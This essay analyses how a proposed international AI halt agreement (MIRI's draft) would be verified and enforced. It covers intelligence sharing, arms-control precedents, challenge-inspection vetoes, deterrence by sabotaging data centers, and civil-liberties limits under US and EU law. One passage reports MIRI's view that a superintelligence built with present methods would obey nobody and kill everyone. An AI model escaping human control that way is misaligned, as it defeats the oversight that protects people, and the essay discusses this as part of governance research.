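Article X makes sharing intelligence riskier for every country except the United States and China, because the technical body has to pass everything it receives to both of them, unfiltered. If Japan reported a hidden Chinese cluster to the body, China would get the report too. A separate clause protects the identity of whistleblowers, but a description of what someone saw may be enough to identify them. Japan would probably do better to tell only the United States.

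Spying on a data center can also look like preparing to attack it. Satellites can't damage what they photograph, but they also can't show what the chips inside a building are computing. To learn that, an agency would probably have to recruit an engineer or break into the network. An intruder who can copy the logs may also be able to delete a model or disable the cooling. A company that discovers the intruder can't easily tell whether the goal was spying or sabotage, and its government may assume it was sabotage.

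### Why access that proves compliance is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals that spend heavily on weapons rarely agree to spend less, when both would be better off and each could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. Their explanation is that an inspector who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack the base. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

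They work it out in a model where one state may arm in secret and another watches it. (Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold if both can arm.) Leaving out the discount for delayed rewards, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheater loses if caught. G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying.

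Others have to watch a state more closely if it can cheat faster. Suppose S is 50, G is 100 and k is 1, which are made-up values. If a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other side has to detect at least 9% of the attempts that haven't succeeded. If the chance is 30%, it has to detect at least 40%.

If spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough on their own, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspections. Otherwise they need an open deal, with inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. Sometimes the least access that would deter cheating is more than the inspected side can safely allow, and then no agreement is possible.

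In the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, governments agreed to limit their fleets. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, which were harder to watch because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections might have solved this, but Britain opposed them because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out how little its promise of protection was worth.

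Iraq had a different reason to resist inspections. The office that had hidden its weapons programs also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, so inspectors investigating the concealment would also learn how he was protected. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. When Iraq obstructed visits to the palaces and the security office, American officials took this as evidence that it still had weapons.

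Intelligence agencies would have less time to catch violations of an AI halt than they had under the naval treaties. A cluster of 10,000 chips can reach the MIRI limit in about a day, so foreign intelligence would have to act very quickly to stop the run. But a single run just over the limit would probably gain the violator little. If gaining anything important takes months of illegal training, spies have a better chance of detecting it in time.

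### Where do AI data centers fit?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when armed forces and businesses use the technology widely.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
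| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on national intelligence or limited access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that both civilians and militaries use widely and whose uses are hard to tell apart. They judge how distinguishable the uses are by the technology's physical features, how it is made, where it is deployed and how quickly it can be converted from one use to the other. An AI halt would require inspectors to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing, which is hard on all four criteria. Both kinds of computing use the same chips, from the same factories, in the same buildings, and an operator can switch between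 them by loading different software. Because businesses and armies both use these chips, a limit on AI computing seems to belong in the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe's findings don't show that an AI agreement would fail. They studied 24 weapons and weapon platforms and left out components such as microprocessors. They expect that most of the technologies they excluded are widely used and have military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones, but they think governments have had little to gain from limiting them. Governments would have much more to gain from limiting advanced AI if they came to see it as a threat to their survival.

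An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks applies both theories to AI and places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. The clusters are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, so they are easier to detect, but a foreign monitor could learn from them how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and which buildings do national-security work. The article's example is an agreement milder than a cap, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. It assumes that both governments want warning of what the other is doing. A country that expected its lead to give it a lasting monopoly would have no reason to provide that warning.

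The article's main requirement is "filterability". The monitoring equipment should separate the proof of compliance from everything else, rather than leave inspectors to promise that they will ignore any secrets they come across. The inspected country should also be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a similar approach. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Its negotiators instead proposed a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing any technical details of the others.

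Filtering is harder for AI because harmless-looking records become informative when combined. A year of reports on chip use could reveal how often a company starts new experiments, especially when read alongside data on its hiring and power consumption. The other side could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. War on the Rocks treats the claim that filtering would work against a determined state as conjecture.

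A government can negotiate limits on what inspectors see, but it can't filter what spies collect, since it doesn't know what they have taken. Refusing inspections to protect secrets may therefore not protect them, because it gives rivals more reason to spy.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs outside a country could pick up an underground explosion but couldn't always tell it from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept, not technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about procedures.

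They never closed the gap. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect by itself, but it didn't ban underground tests. It did a lot to reduce radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. An AI agreement could have the same problem. If governments banned only what satellites can see, such as enormous new data centers, companies could keep training models in the ones they already have.

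In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in 1972, the two governments also avoided inspections by limiting things that satellites could count, including missile silos. Satellites couldn't see how many warheads each missile carried, so SALT I didn't limit warheads, and both sides added thousands of them without breaking the rules. Similarly, satellites can count large data centers but can't see what the chips inside are computing.

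Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I after an attempt to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe think it also mattered that the missiles had changed. By the 1970s they sat in underground silos at isolated sites, which looked nothing like the launch pads for civilian rockets. Both explanations are plausible, but the second is more useful for AI because an agreement can make permitted and forbidden work look different. Inference-only chips would do this, though an inspector would still have to check that the chips were what their owner claimed.

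SALT I also protected the satellites it relied on. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to deliberately hide things from them. Article X repeats both promises. A government can keep them at a missile silo by leaving the roof uncovered, but it is less clear what they would require at a data center. Encryption hides a cluster's work from foreign eavesdroppers, but every cloud company also uses it to protect customers from thieves. A later US-Soviet treaty, SALT II, restricted the encryption of missile-test signals, but a similar rule for data centers would do far more damage. The promises also wouldn't stop either country from arresting the other's spies. In practice, they protect satellites but do little to protect the methods that could reveal a workload.

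### Can a suspect veto its own inspection?

Article X combines intelligence with challenge inspections, so a government with a credible tip can request an inspection. The host country must grant access within 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for the inspection. During those 24 hours, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

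The council's unanimity rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites, since nothing in Article III or Article X requires a suspected country to recuse itself. Both the inspected country and the accuser must also approve the inspectors, who would presumably be chosen from lists drawn up in advance.

The need for consent also undermines the 24-hour limit, which starts only when the council calls for the inspection. China would hear about a request concerning a Chinese site as soon as the council considered it, and could spend a week discussing the evidence while someone emptied the building. A hundred chips fit into 13 servers weighing less than two tonnes in total, which one truck could carry. Ten thousand chips would need 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes, plus the racks and cooling, and satellites might well detect the trucks.

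Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, a challenge inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Copying this rule wouldn't help a two-member council, because excluding the suspect would let the accuser decide alone, and excluding both would leave no one to vote.

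Dropping the vote would be simpler. Under New START, Russia and the United States could each carry out 18 inspections a year without asking a council first, although only at declared sites. The MIRI agreement could give its two leading members a similar right to a fixed number of challenge inspections. The limit of 20 would then be useful, because it would stop either country from harassing the other with endless visits. Each government would have to accept that some of the 20 would be made without specific evidence of a violation, and military sites would need special rules about what inspectors may see.

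If a country refused an inspection, the other side might still treat the refusal as a violation, impose sanctions or leave the agreement. But Iraq refused visits when it had no active weapons programs, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt. The veto matters less for other countries. If the United States and China agreed to inspect a site in Canada or India, the host country would have no vote on the council.

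### Countries that don't join

Inspectors have no right to enter a country that hasn't signed, so members would have to depend mostly on intelligence there. MIRI warns that the cost could discourage small countries from joining, especially early on, when few members would be watching many outsiders. Small countries have few satellites or agents of their own, so they would also have to trust what the Americans or Chinese told them. Article X encourages but doesn't require members to help look for dangerous projects outside the agreement.

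A member could also cheat by moving its research to a country that hasn't signed. To prevent this, MIRI proposes making it illegal for people and companies from member states to assist banned research anywhere. To enforce the rule, intelligence agencies would have to notice when researchers moved abroad and find out what they did there. A scientist who took an ordinary job in a non-member country might therefore attract the attention of several governments.

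The agreement would make much of this spying unnecessary by limiting sales of AI chips to non-members and stopping them from renting members' chips to train frontier models. MIRI would also offer rewards for joining, such as access to members' computing clusters. Only a few outsiders would then be worth watching closely.

Some places could accept inspections without joining an agreement. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, which would matter a great deal because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

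### Sabotage in place of inspections

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents a way for rivals to restrain each other without inspections. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If a state saw a rival trying to gain control of the world through AI, it would sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and then, if necessary, by bombing data centers. Knowing this, each side would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that relying on every great power to halt voluntarily leads to "toothless treaties".

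*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the world may end up in this situation by default. It describes escalation from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centers or chip supply chains. If the threat is credible, governments might police their own companies to avoid provoking rivals, without anyone having to carry out an attack.

The arrangement avoids some of the problems with secret evidence. A state that acts alone doesn't have to show its sources to anyone or win a vote in a council that includes the suspect. But it can attack by mistake. In 2002 American agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons programs after years of close attention, and a hidden AI cluster would be harder to recognize than many weapons factories.

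Sabotage also has to come in time. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a case in which thousands of AI systems doing research around the clock fit a decade of AI development into a year. If foreign intelligence took three months to notice such a project, the project would have made two and a half years of progress at the old rate. By then someone could have copied the model to another site, and destroying the first data center wouldn't destroy the copy.

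MIRI's work on non-members raises a further objection. A government may take the risk if it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it, and rivals that aren't sure they can stop it may start racing too. Deterrence depends on everyone expecting the sabotage to work, but nobody can demonstrate this in advance, because showing a rival how you would break into its data center helps it fix the weakness.

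Sabotage slowed Iran's nuclear program but didn't end it. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, and other acts of sabotage followed, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States still bombed the country's nuclear sites. Sabotage against a nuclear-armed rival would be far more dangerous than it was against Iran.

This arrangement would also intrude on privacy. To threaten a data center credibly, an agency would want constant access to its networks, well before it had any evidence of wrongdoing. The arrangement wouldn't produce a halt, because companies could keep improving their models until a rival government felt threatened enough to act, and nobody would know exactly where that point was. The MIRI agreement also allows for cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of hardware as later steps, but it first sets a limit in FLOP, so a government can know when it is breaking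 the rules.

### When would intelligence be enough?

Governments could probably rely on intelligence alone if they banned only things that are large, slow to build and easy to recognize. A ban on new data centers above 100 megawatts would be a reasonable modern equivalent of the naval treaties. An order to switch off the biggest existing sites might also work, since infrared images could show whether a building was still giving off heat. Neither would stop a determined government from using smaller sites, but that government would have fewer chips and so take longer to catch up.

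Intelligence can't replace inspections if the agreement lets data centers keep running but limits what they compute, because someone has to check the computations from inside. Inspectors depend on intelligence to know where to look for hidden clusters. In both cases, inspectors can also clear an innocent country, which spies find very hard to do.

Any agreement that leaves AI chips in use would therefore need both espionage and inspections, and the two have to stay separate enough for governments to keep admitting the inspectors. Article X protects this separation poorly, because it requires inspectors to report only what is relevant to the agreement but gives every report to the American and Chinese intelligence efforts. If either country believed that the other's spies were choosing the inspectors or writing their questions, it would have the same reason as Iraq to shut the inspectors out.

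## What would enforcement cost companies and individuals in civil liberties?

A government that signs an AI agreement promises to open data centers to inspection, but it doesn't own most of them. The owners, their customers and their staff haven't signed the agreement, and in the United States they have constitutional rights that a treaty can't remove. Enforcement would affect at least five groups.

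| Who | What they could lose | Main powers used |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center operators | Trade secrets, control of their premises | Inspections, sensors, orders to switch off |
| Cloud customers | Privacy, trade secrets | Identity checks, job logs, stored conversations |
| Chip buyers | Privacy | Sales records, location tracking |
| Researchers | Privacy, freedom of association | Interviews, employment tracking, resident auditors |
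| Owners of small clusters | Property, privacy at home | Forced moves, searches, undercover police |

### Data-center operators

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a business owner, Bill Barlow, and ruled that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. In September 1975 a federal safety inspector had asked to look around Barlow's electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business; it had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant and refused to let the inspector in when he didn't have one.

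Inspection warrants are easier to get than criminal ones. The government can get one without evidence that a particular business broke the law, as long as it shows that it chose the business under reasonable general standards. A rule that inspectors visit every site with more than 1,000 AI chips would probably qualify. A judge can approve the visit without warning the owner.

A warrant covers a visit, whereas Article VII of the MIRI agreement requires continuous monitoring on site. Congress would probably try to use an exception for "closely regulated" industries, which officials can inspect without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court approved an inspection in which five plainclothes police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen cars. It set three conditions:

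- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
- the regulation needs warrantless inspections to work;
- the law does the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognized only four such industries, which the digital-rights group EFF lists as alcohol, guns, mining and automobile junkyards. That year it refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no comparable risk to the public. A government that had joined a treaty to prevent human extinction would certainly claim that data centers do pose such a risk. Data centers have no long history of regulation, but in an earlier ruling on stone quarries the court gave more weight to how pervasive and regular the regulation was than to how long it had existed. The exception therefore seems available for large AI data centers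 if Congress writes a detailed law, though it would be harder to apply to a university that owns 24 chips.

Congress might not be able to avoid Fourth Amendment problems by making inspections a condition of a license. A court allowed a challenge to a law that allegedly required people to give up Fourth Amendment rights to get a license, according to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center.

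Inspectors could also destroy the value of a trade secret by passing it on. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a company's secret pesticide data as property. The government would owe compensation if it disclosed data that it had promised to keep confidential, but not if the law already provided for disclosure when the company submitted the data. An AI law could therefore reduce the compensation owed by stating in advance that Chinese inspectors would see the code, leaving companies to bear more of the loss.

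Even a power sensor raises a property question. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that a cable company's boxes and wires on a landlord's roof were a taking of property that required compensation. The usual payment under the New York law at issue was one dollar.

### Foreign inspectors in private plants

The closest American precedent for foreign inspectors is the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors work for an international organization in The Hague. The law requires the government to tell a plant's owner who is coming and why the plant was chosen, and to ask for consent to the inspection. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason."

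If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, this is an administrative warrant, which the judge must grant if the government swears that the visit follows the convention's rules. In the lower-risk categories, software picks the plants at random, and the warrant rules allow no more than 20 routine inspections a year nationwide. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant, and must show probable cause that someone has broken the law and give the judge the accusing country's evidence. Once a judge has approved an inspection, refusing it is illegal.

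The law also limits what inspectors can see and take. They may not examine research, personnel, pricing or patent data unless the convention requires it. They can't send samples to a laboratory outside the United States. If they leak a trade secret, the company can sue the American government, so taxpayers bear part of the risk. The president can refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention has no matching exception, so a refusal would probably break it.

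Congress used the same sequence of consent and then a warrant for nuclear inspectors under the Additional Protocol. It could do so again for AI, but the law would need several changes. One would concern research data, which AI inspectors would need to see because Article IV of the MIRI agreement requires companies to show their training code. A warrant for a chemical plant also has to state when the inspection will end, which wouldn't work for inspectors who stay on site. The U.S. Code allows individual plants to agree on other procedures, and operators of large data centers might prefer that to going to court repeatedly.

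Challenge inspections would be harder to reconcile with the Fourth Amendment. A fixed quota of surprise visits that required no evidence would solve the veto problem between the United States and China, but it would fail the probable-cause test at private American sites whose owners refused entry. If the evidence came from a spy, a judge would have to see it within the 24 hours that the MIRI agreement allows. Nobody knows how well the criminal-warrant procedure works, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the United States kept the president's right to refuse inspections and applied it to data centers, China would want the same right, and either country could use it to hide a site.

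### Inspectors who stay

Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for continuous inspection, nuclear power and meat production. Each nuclear power plant has two resident inspectors. The operator must give them office space and the same access as regular employees, and may not warn staff that an inspector has arrived. Meat companies can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site.

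American law already allows continuous inspection of some private businesses, but inspecting an AI company would expose more of its valuable secrets. A meat inspector looks at carcasses and learns little that a competitor could use. A nuclear inspector sees more, but many American reactors are decades old and their operators make money by selling electricity. An AI company's methods are a large part of its value, and half of its inspectors would represent a rival government.

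The MIRI agreement allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, such as military data centers. Private companies could therefore face some of the most intrusive inspections, even though a government might have more to hide.

### Cloud customers and chip buyers

The 2015 hotel case also affects how officials may demand records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest information for 90 days and show it to any police officer on demand. The court struck this down five to four because hotels had no chance to get the demand reviewed before complying, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. An administrative subpoena, which the hotel can challenge, is enough to obtain the records. Police who suspect tampering may seize the register while the challenge is pending, according to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down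 Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*.

A cloud company should get the same protection for its job logs, but it may hand them over without objecting. Its customers have weaker rights, because American courts have traditionally held that people who give information to a business can't expect it to stay private from the government.

The Supreme Court has narrowed that rule for phones. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended this ruling to a few hours of location data held by Google, so police generally need a warrant for that too.

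A phone's movements can show where its owner sleeps, prays and sees a doctor. A record that a company rented 500 chips for a week shows nothing like that, so courts may not extend these rulings to job logs. The argument for extending them is much stronger for stored chatbot conversations, which inspectors would use if they re-ran samples of a company's work.

*Chatrie* is also relevant to searches that don't start with a suspect. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) explains that police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union asked Google which phones had been nearby. An inspector looking for a training run split among several accounts would similarly ask cloud companies which customers had used a certain amount of computing. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* reports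 that the Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was specific enough. Their answer could determine whether a search of everyone's job logs is legal.

People who buy a few chips would have little legal protection for the record of the sale, because the seller holds it. They would have more protection against tracking once the chip is in their home, because the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Karo* (1984) that monitoring a hidden radio beeper inside a house was a search. The government could argue that owners consent to tracking when they accept software updates that include it, but that consent isn't very free if refusing an update leaves their software insecure.

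### Researchers

Apart from the free-speech problems of a research ban, monitoring could discourage researchers from meeting and working together. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership list because exposure could lead to reprisals and deter people from joining. An international register of AI conference attendees might also keep people away, though a government trying to prevent a catastrophe would have a much better reason for wanting it than Alabama had.

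Compulsory interviews could also force people to incriminate themselves. In the United States, people can normally refuse to answer a question if the answer might help convict them of a crime. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that fear of prosecution in a foreign country isn't enough to justify refusing. It left open a possible exception where countries adopt similar criminal laws and collect evidence for each other, which is roughly what an AI agreement might create. Until a court decided whether the exception applied, a Chinese researcher in California might have to tell American and Chinese officials about work for which China could later prosecute.

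The penalties might be harsh. Article IX calls for proportionate penalties, but Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

### Owners of small clusters

Someone with 24 H100s would own about $750,000 of equipment at 2025 prices, and the MIRI agreement would make them move it to a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays fair compensation. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court confirmed that the government has to pay for movable goods it takes, as well as land.

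But the owner would keep the chips and use them over the internet, so a court might decide that the government had only regulated them and owed nothing. The owner would have a stronger case for payment if the government destroyed the chips. At the same price, the world's 20 million AI chips would cost about $630 billion.

Police looking for hidden chips would sometimes have to search homes and garages, where the exception for closely regulated businesses would be little help. They would normally need a criminal warrant and evidence about that address. They couldn't avoid the warrant requirement by using thermal cameras. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that federal agents had searched a house when they pointed a thermal camera at it from a car to look for marijuana lamps. Factories have less protection, since in 1986 the court allowed the government to photograph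 a chemical plant from the air without a warrant.

An owner could also become a violator without buying anything. The technical body's director can use the 30-day emergency power over FLOP limits to also lower the 16-chip limit or widen the research ban. Someone with ten exempt chips could then have an undeclared cluster overnight. Any criminal law based on the agreement would need a grace period so that owners could learn of a new rule before being punished for breaking it.

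### Personal information in training data

People whose information appears in training data would have the least say. A hospital training a model large enough to need approval would have to let inspectors see the patient records it used, or risk losing permission to train. Scher and colleagues expect the data to include health and banking records as well as trade secrets. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building.

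Inspectors couldn't read much of the training data. By a common rule of thumb, a language model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would use about 1.3 trillion tokens of text, which one person would need about 32,000 years to read full-time. Software would have to do most of the searching, so people might need to see only the passages it flagged. The hospital could also remove names before the inspection, as long as inspectors could confirm that it trained on the same edited files.

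The rule against taking data away has a gap, because a company also has to hand over saved versions of its model on request. Models memorize some of their training text, so a patient's details could be taken off site in the model's weights. The draft is also unclear about who could see those weights. Article XIII says governments won't get access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees, but under Article X the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives.

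### What European law adds

European law also protects businesses from searches. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that French competition officials had violated companies' rights by searching their offices without a judge's approval. It has since accepted some warrantless searches if a court can properly review them afterwards.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, ask for access to source code, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could learn many of a company's secrets this way, but must keep them confidential. The articles that grant these powers don't mention entering data centers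 or monitoring chips, so a halt would probably need new legislation.

Personal data would be a bigger obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, lets officials process personal data to carry out a legal duty, but only as much as they need. It also restricts sending it to countries without comparable protection. In 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely. TikTok appealed. An inspector's report to Beijing could break the same rule if it contained details about European patients. The regulation has exceptions for important public interests, though regulators read them narrowly.

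European courts can also refuse to apply an international decision that violates basic rights. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down a freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN Security Council had listed as a supporter of terrorism. The court found that he had been given no chance to see or answer the evidence against him. If a European government closed a company's cluster on the basis of secret American or Chinese intelligence, the company could make the same complaint.

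### Would the powers stay limited?

A government with all these powers would know who owns AI chips, what many people use them for, and where AI researchers work. It might also be able to turn chips off remotely, since Article VII lists remote deactivation as a possible tool. An official who wanted to stop a newspaper from using its own small cluster to search leaked documents wouldn't have to prove that the newspaper had done anything wrong, because the MIRI agreement requires declared chips to be off whenever inspectors can't confirm that they are complying.

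Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralized chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but they argue that continuing as now threatens liberty much more. They think a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the superintelligence obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They say a halt would give governments time to prevent that.

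The weak point in this reply is its assumption that a few people could rule through superintelligence. They could do so only if it obeyed them, and MIRI thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely obey nobody and kill everyone. Extinction would end liberty too, so the reply still works, but it then depends mostly on the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is tiny has much less reason to accept the powers.

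The reply also compares MIRI's agreement with having no agreement. European courts ask whether a milder measure would achieve the same purpose, and American courts ask something similar when basic rights are at stake. Milder measures exist, such as a higher compute limit or a ban on making new AI chips. MIRI may be right that these are too weak, but that depends on how AI progresses, and the threat to liberty from superintelligence doesn't settle it.

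So the reply can show that the powers are worth the loss of civil liberties, but whether they are limited depends on the safeguards. Scher and colleagues mention control by several countries, narrowly defined authority, and transparency, which they say governments could probably put in place.

The articles provide only some protection for civil liberties. The American and Chinese vetoes on the Executive Council protect the two governments from each other, but neither government has much reason to object when the other mistreats its own citizens. The authority is narrow in some respects, since small training runs need no approval and research on particular applications stays legal. But Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover things like spellcheck.

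Transparency is the weakest of the three. The technical body may publish detailed information about its tests of AI models if that could reduce the risk of extinction, but nothing requires it to tell the public how many sites it has searched or closed. By contrast, the American chemical weapons law requires the president to report to Congress every year, partly in unclassified form, on the number of inspections and the companies that must declare their chemicals. The MIRI agreement protects whistleblowers who report hidden chips or forbidden training, but it is less clear that it would protect an official who revealed that a government was using the register of researchers to track its critics.

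Scher and colleagues also point out that the United States already surveils people extensively, including Americans, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. These precedents show that a democracy can adopt such powers, but not that it will use them only for their original purpose.

A company or researcher who suffered an abuse would have no right to complain under the agreement, because only governments can use its dispute procedure. They would have to go to their own country's courts, so the same power could be tightly limited in one member country and almost unlimited in another.

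## Does verification burden open societies more than closed ones?

The United States and China would have the same duties under the MIRI agreement, but those duties would burden them differently. Americans already publish much of what inspectors would ask for and the Chinese publish less, which makes an agreement harder for China to accept. But American officials often need a judge's permission to enter a private building, and an American engineer who reports a hidden cluster risks less than a Chinese one. These two differences mostly put the United States at a disadvantage.

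### What rivals already know

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta report their capital spending every quarter, much of which goes to data centers. Local governments in the United States publish building permits, and lawsuits make internal emails public. Chinese companies reveal less about their hardware. Alibaba reports to American investors because its shares trade in New York, but Huawei isn't listed on any stock exchange, and in 2023 some Chinese data services stopped showing company records to foreign users.

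Suppose, using invented figures, that foreign analysts can already locate 80% of American AI chips but only 40% of Chinese ones. If each country hands over a complete register, China learns where the other 20% of American chips are, and the United States learns where the other 60% of Chinese chips are. The same disclosure therefore reveals three times as large a share of China's chips. That loss of secrecy matters to a government that thinks secrecy protects it from a stronger rival, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

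An inspector reading training code, however, would probably learn more that was new at an American company than at a Chinese one. Several leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, release their models' weights and publish papers on how they trained them, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models' weights and most of their methods secret.

### Warrants and orders

Private companies own most of the large American AI data centers, and they can insist on a warrant before letting inspectors in. In China, three state-owned telecoms companies run many data centers, and private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent run others. The government also has leverage over the private firms, because a 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work and state funds own small stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba.

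The Chinese government could therefore open a data center to foreigners faster than the American government could, if it wanted to. Audit inspections are a partial precedent. For more than a decade, China refused to let American regulators inspect the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law threatening to remove those companies from American exchanges. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, American inspectors started work in Hong Kong the next month, and by December their agency said it had received complete access. The obstacle had been the Chinese government's unwillingness, which ended after refusal put the companies' listings at risk.

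A government that can order a company to admit inspectors can also order it to hide chips before they arrive. The American government would find it harder to make a company hide chips, because the company's lawyers might object or its staff might talk. Legal limits on the government slow inspections down, but they also make an American promise to comply somewhat easier to believe. They help less with classified military projects, where the United States can also bind people to secrecy.

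### Who would report a hidden cluster?

If fear of punishment cut each person's yearly chance of reporting a hidden cluster from the 1% assumed earlier to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 50 people reports it in a given year would fall from about 39% to about 5%.

Chinese informants have good reason to be afraid. Between 2010 and 2012, according to former American officials, China killed or imprisoned more than a dozen people who were spying for the CIA. In 2023 China widened its legal definition of espionage to cover any documents or data related to national security. An American who reveals a classified program can also go to prison, so the difference in risk between Chinese and American informants is smaller for secret military projects than for private companies.

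The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that even a 0.1% annual chance of each employee reporting a secret program may be too high an estimate. The Soviet program expanded from about the time the country signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. American intelligence agencies were still arguing about whether it existed when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. At a 0.1% rate, with employees acting independently, someone would almost certainly have reported it in the first few years, though many of them probably didn't know what the whole program was for.

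Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. American officials would find their assumption particularly hard to test because they have so few Chinese informants.

### The United States withdraws its own demand

During the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the United States asked for challenge inspections of factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice. According to a recollection in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), some officials who opposed a treaty argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because the demand was unrealistic and they wanted the talks to fail.

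In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, himself proposed very strict inspections of missile sites and factories as well as chemical weapons installations. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies were already resisting the American proposal, fearing the Soviets might accept it. Time reported that year that nobody had thought seriously about Soviet inspectors using the same rights in the United States. A Pentagon official said the idea of them walking around an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall." By the end of the month, American negotiators had asked to limit challenge inspections to a few facilities.

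The White House gave a different reason. Moscow had agreed to scrap all the missiles worldwide, so there would be no legal factories or launch sites left to check. A complete ban makes checking easier, but it doesn't explain why the FBI and CIA were worried about American plants. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) write in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* that the United States had run into "its own legal and political constraints on intrusiveness."

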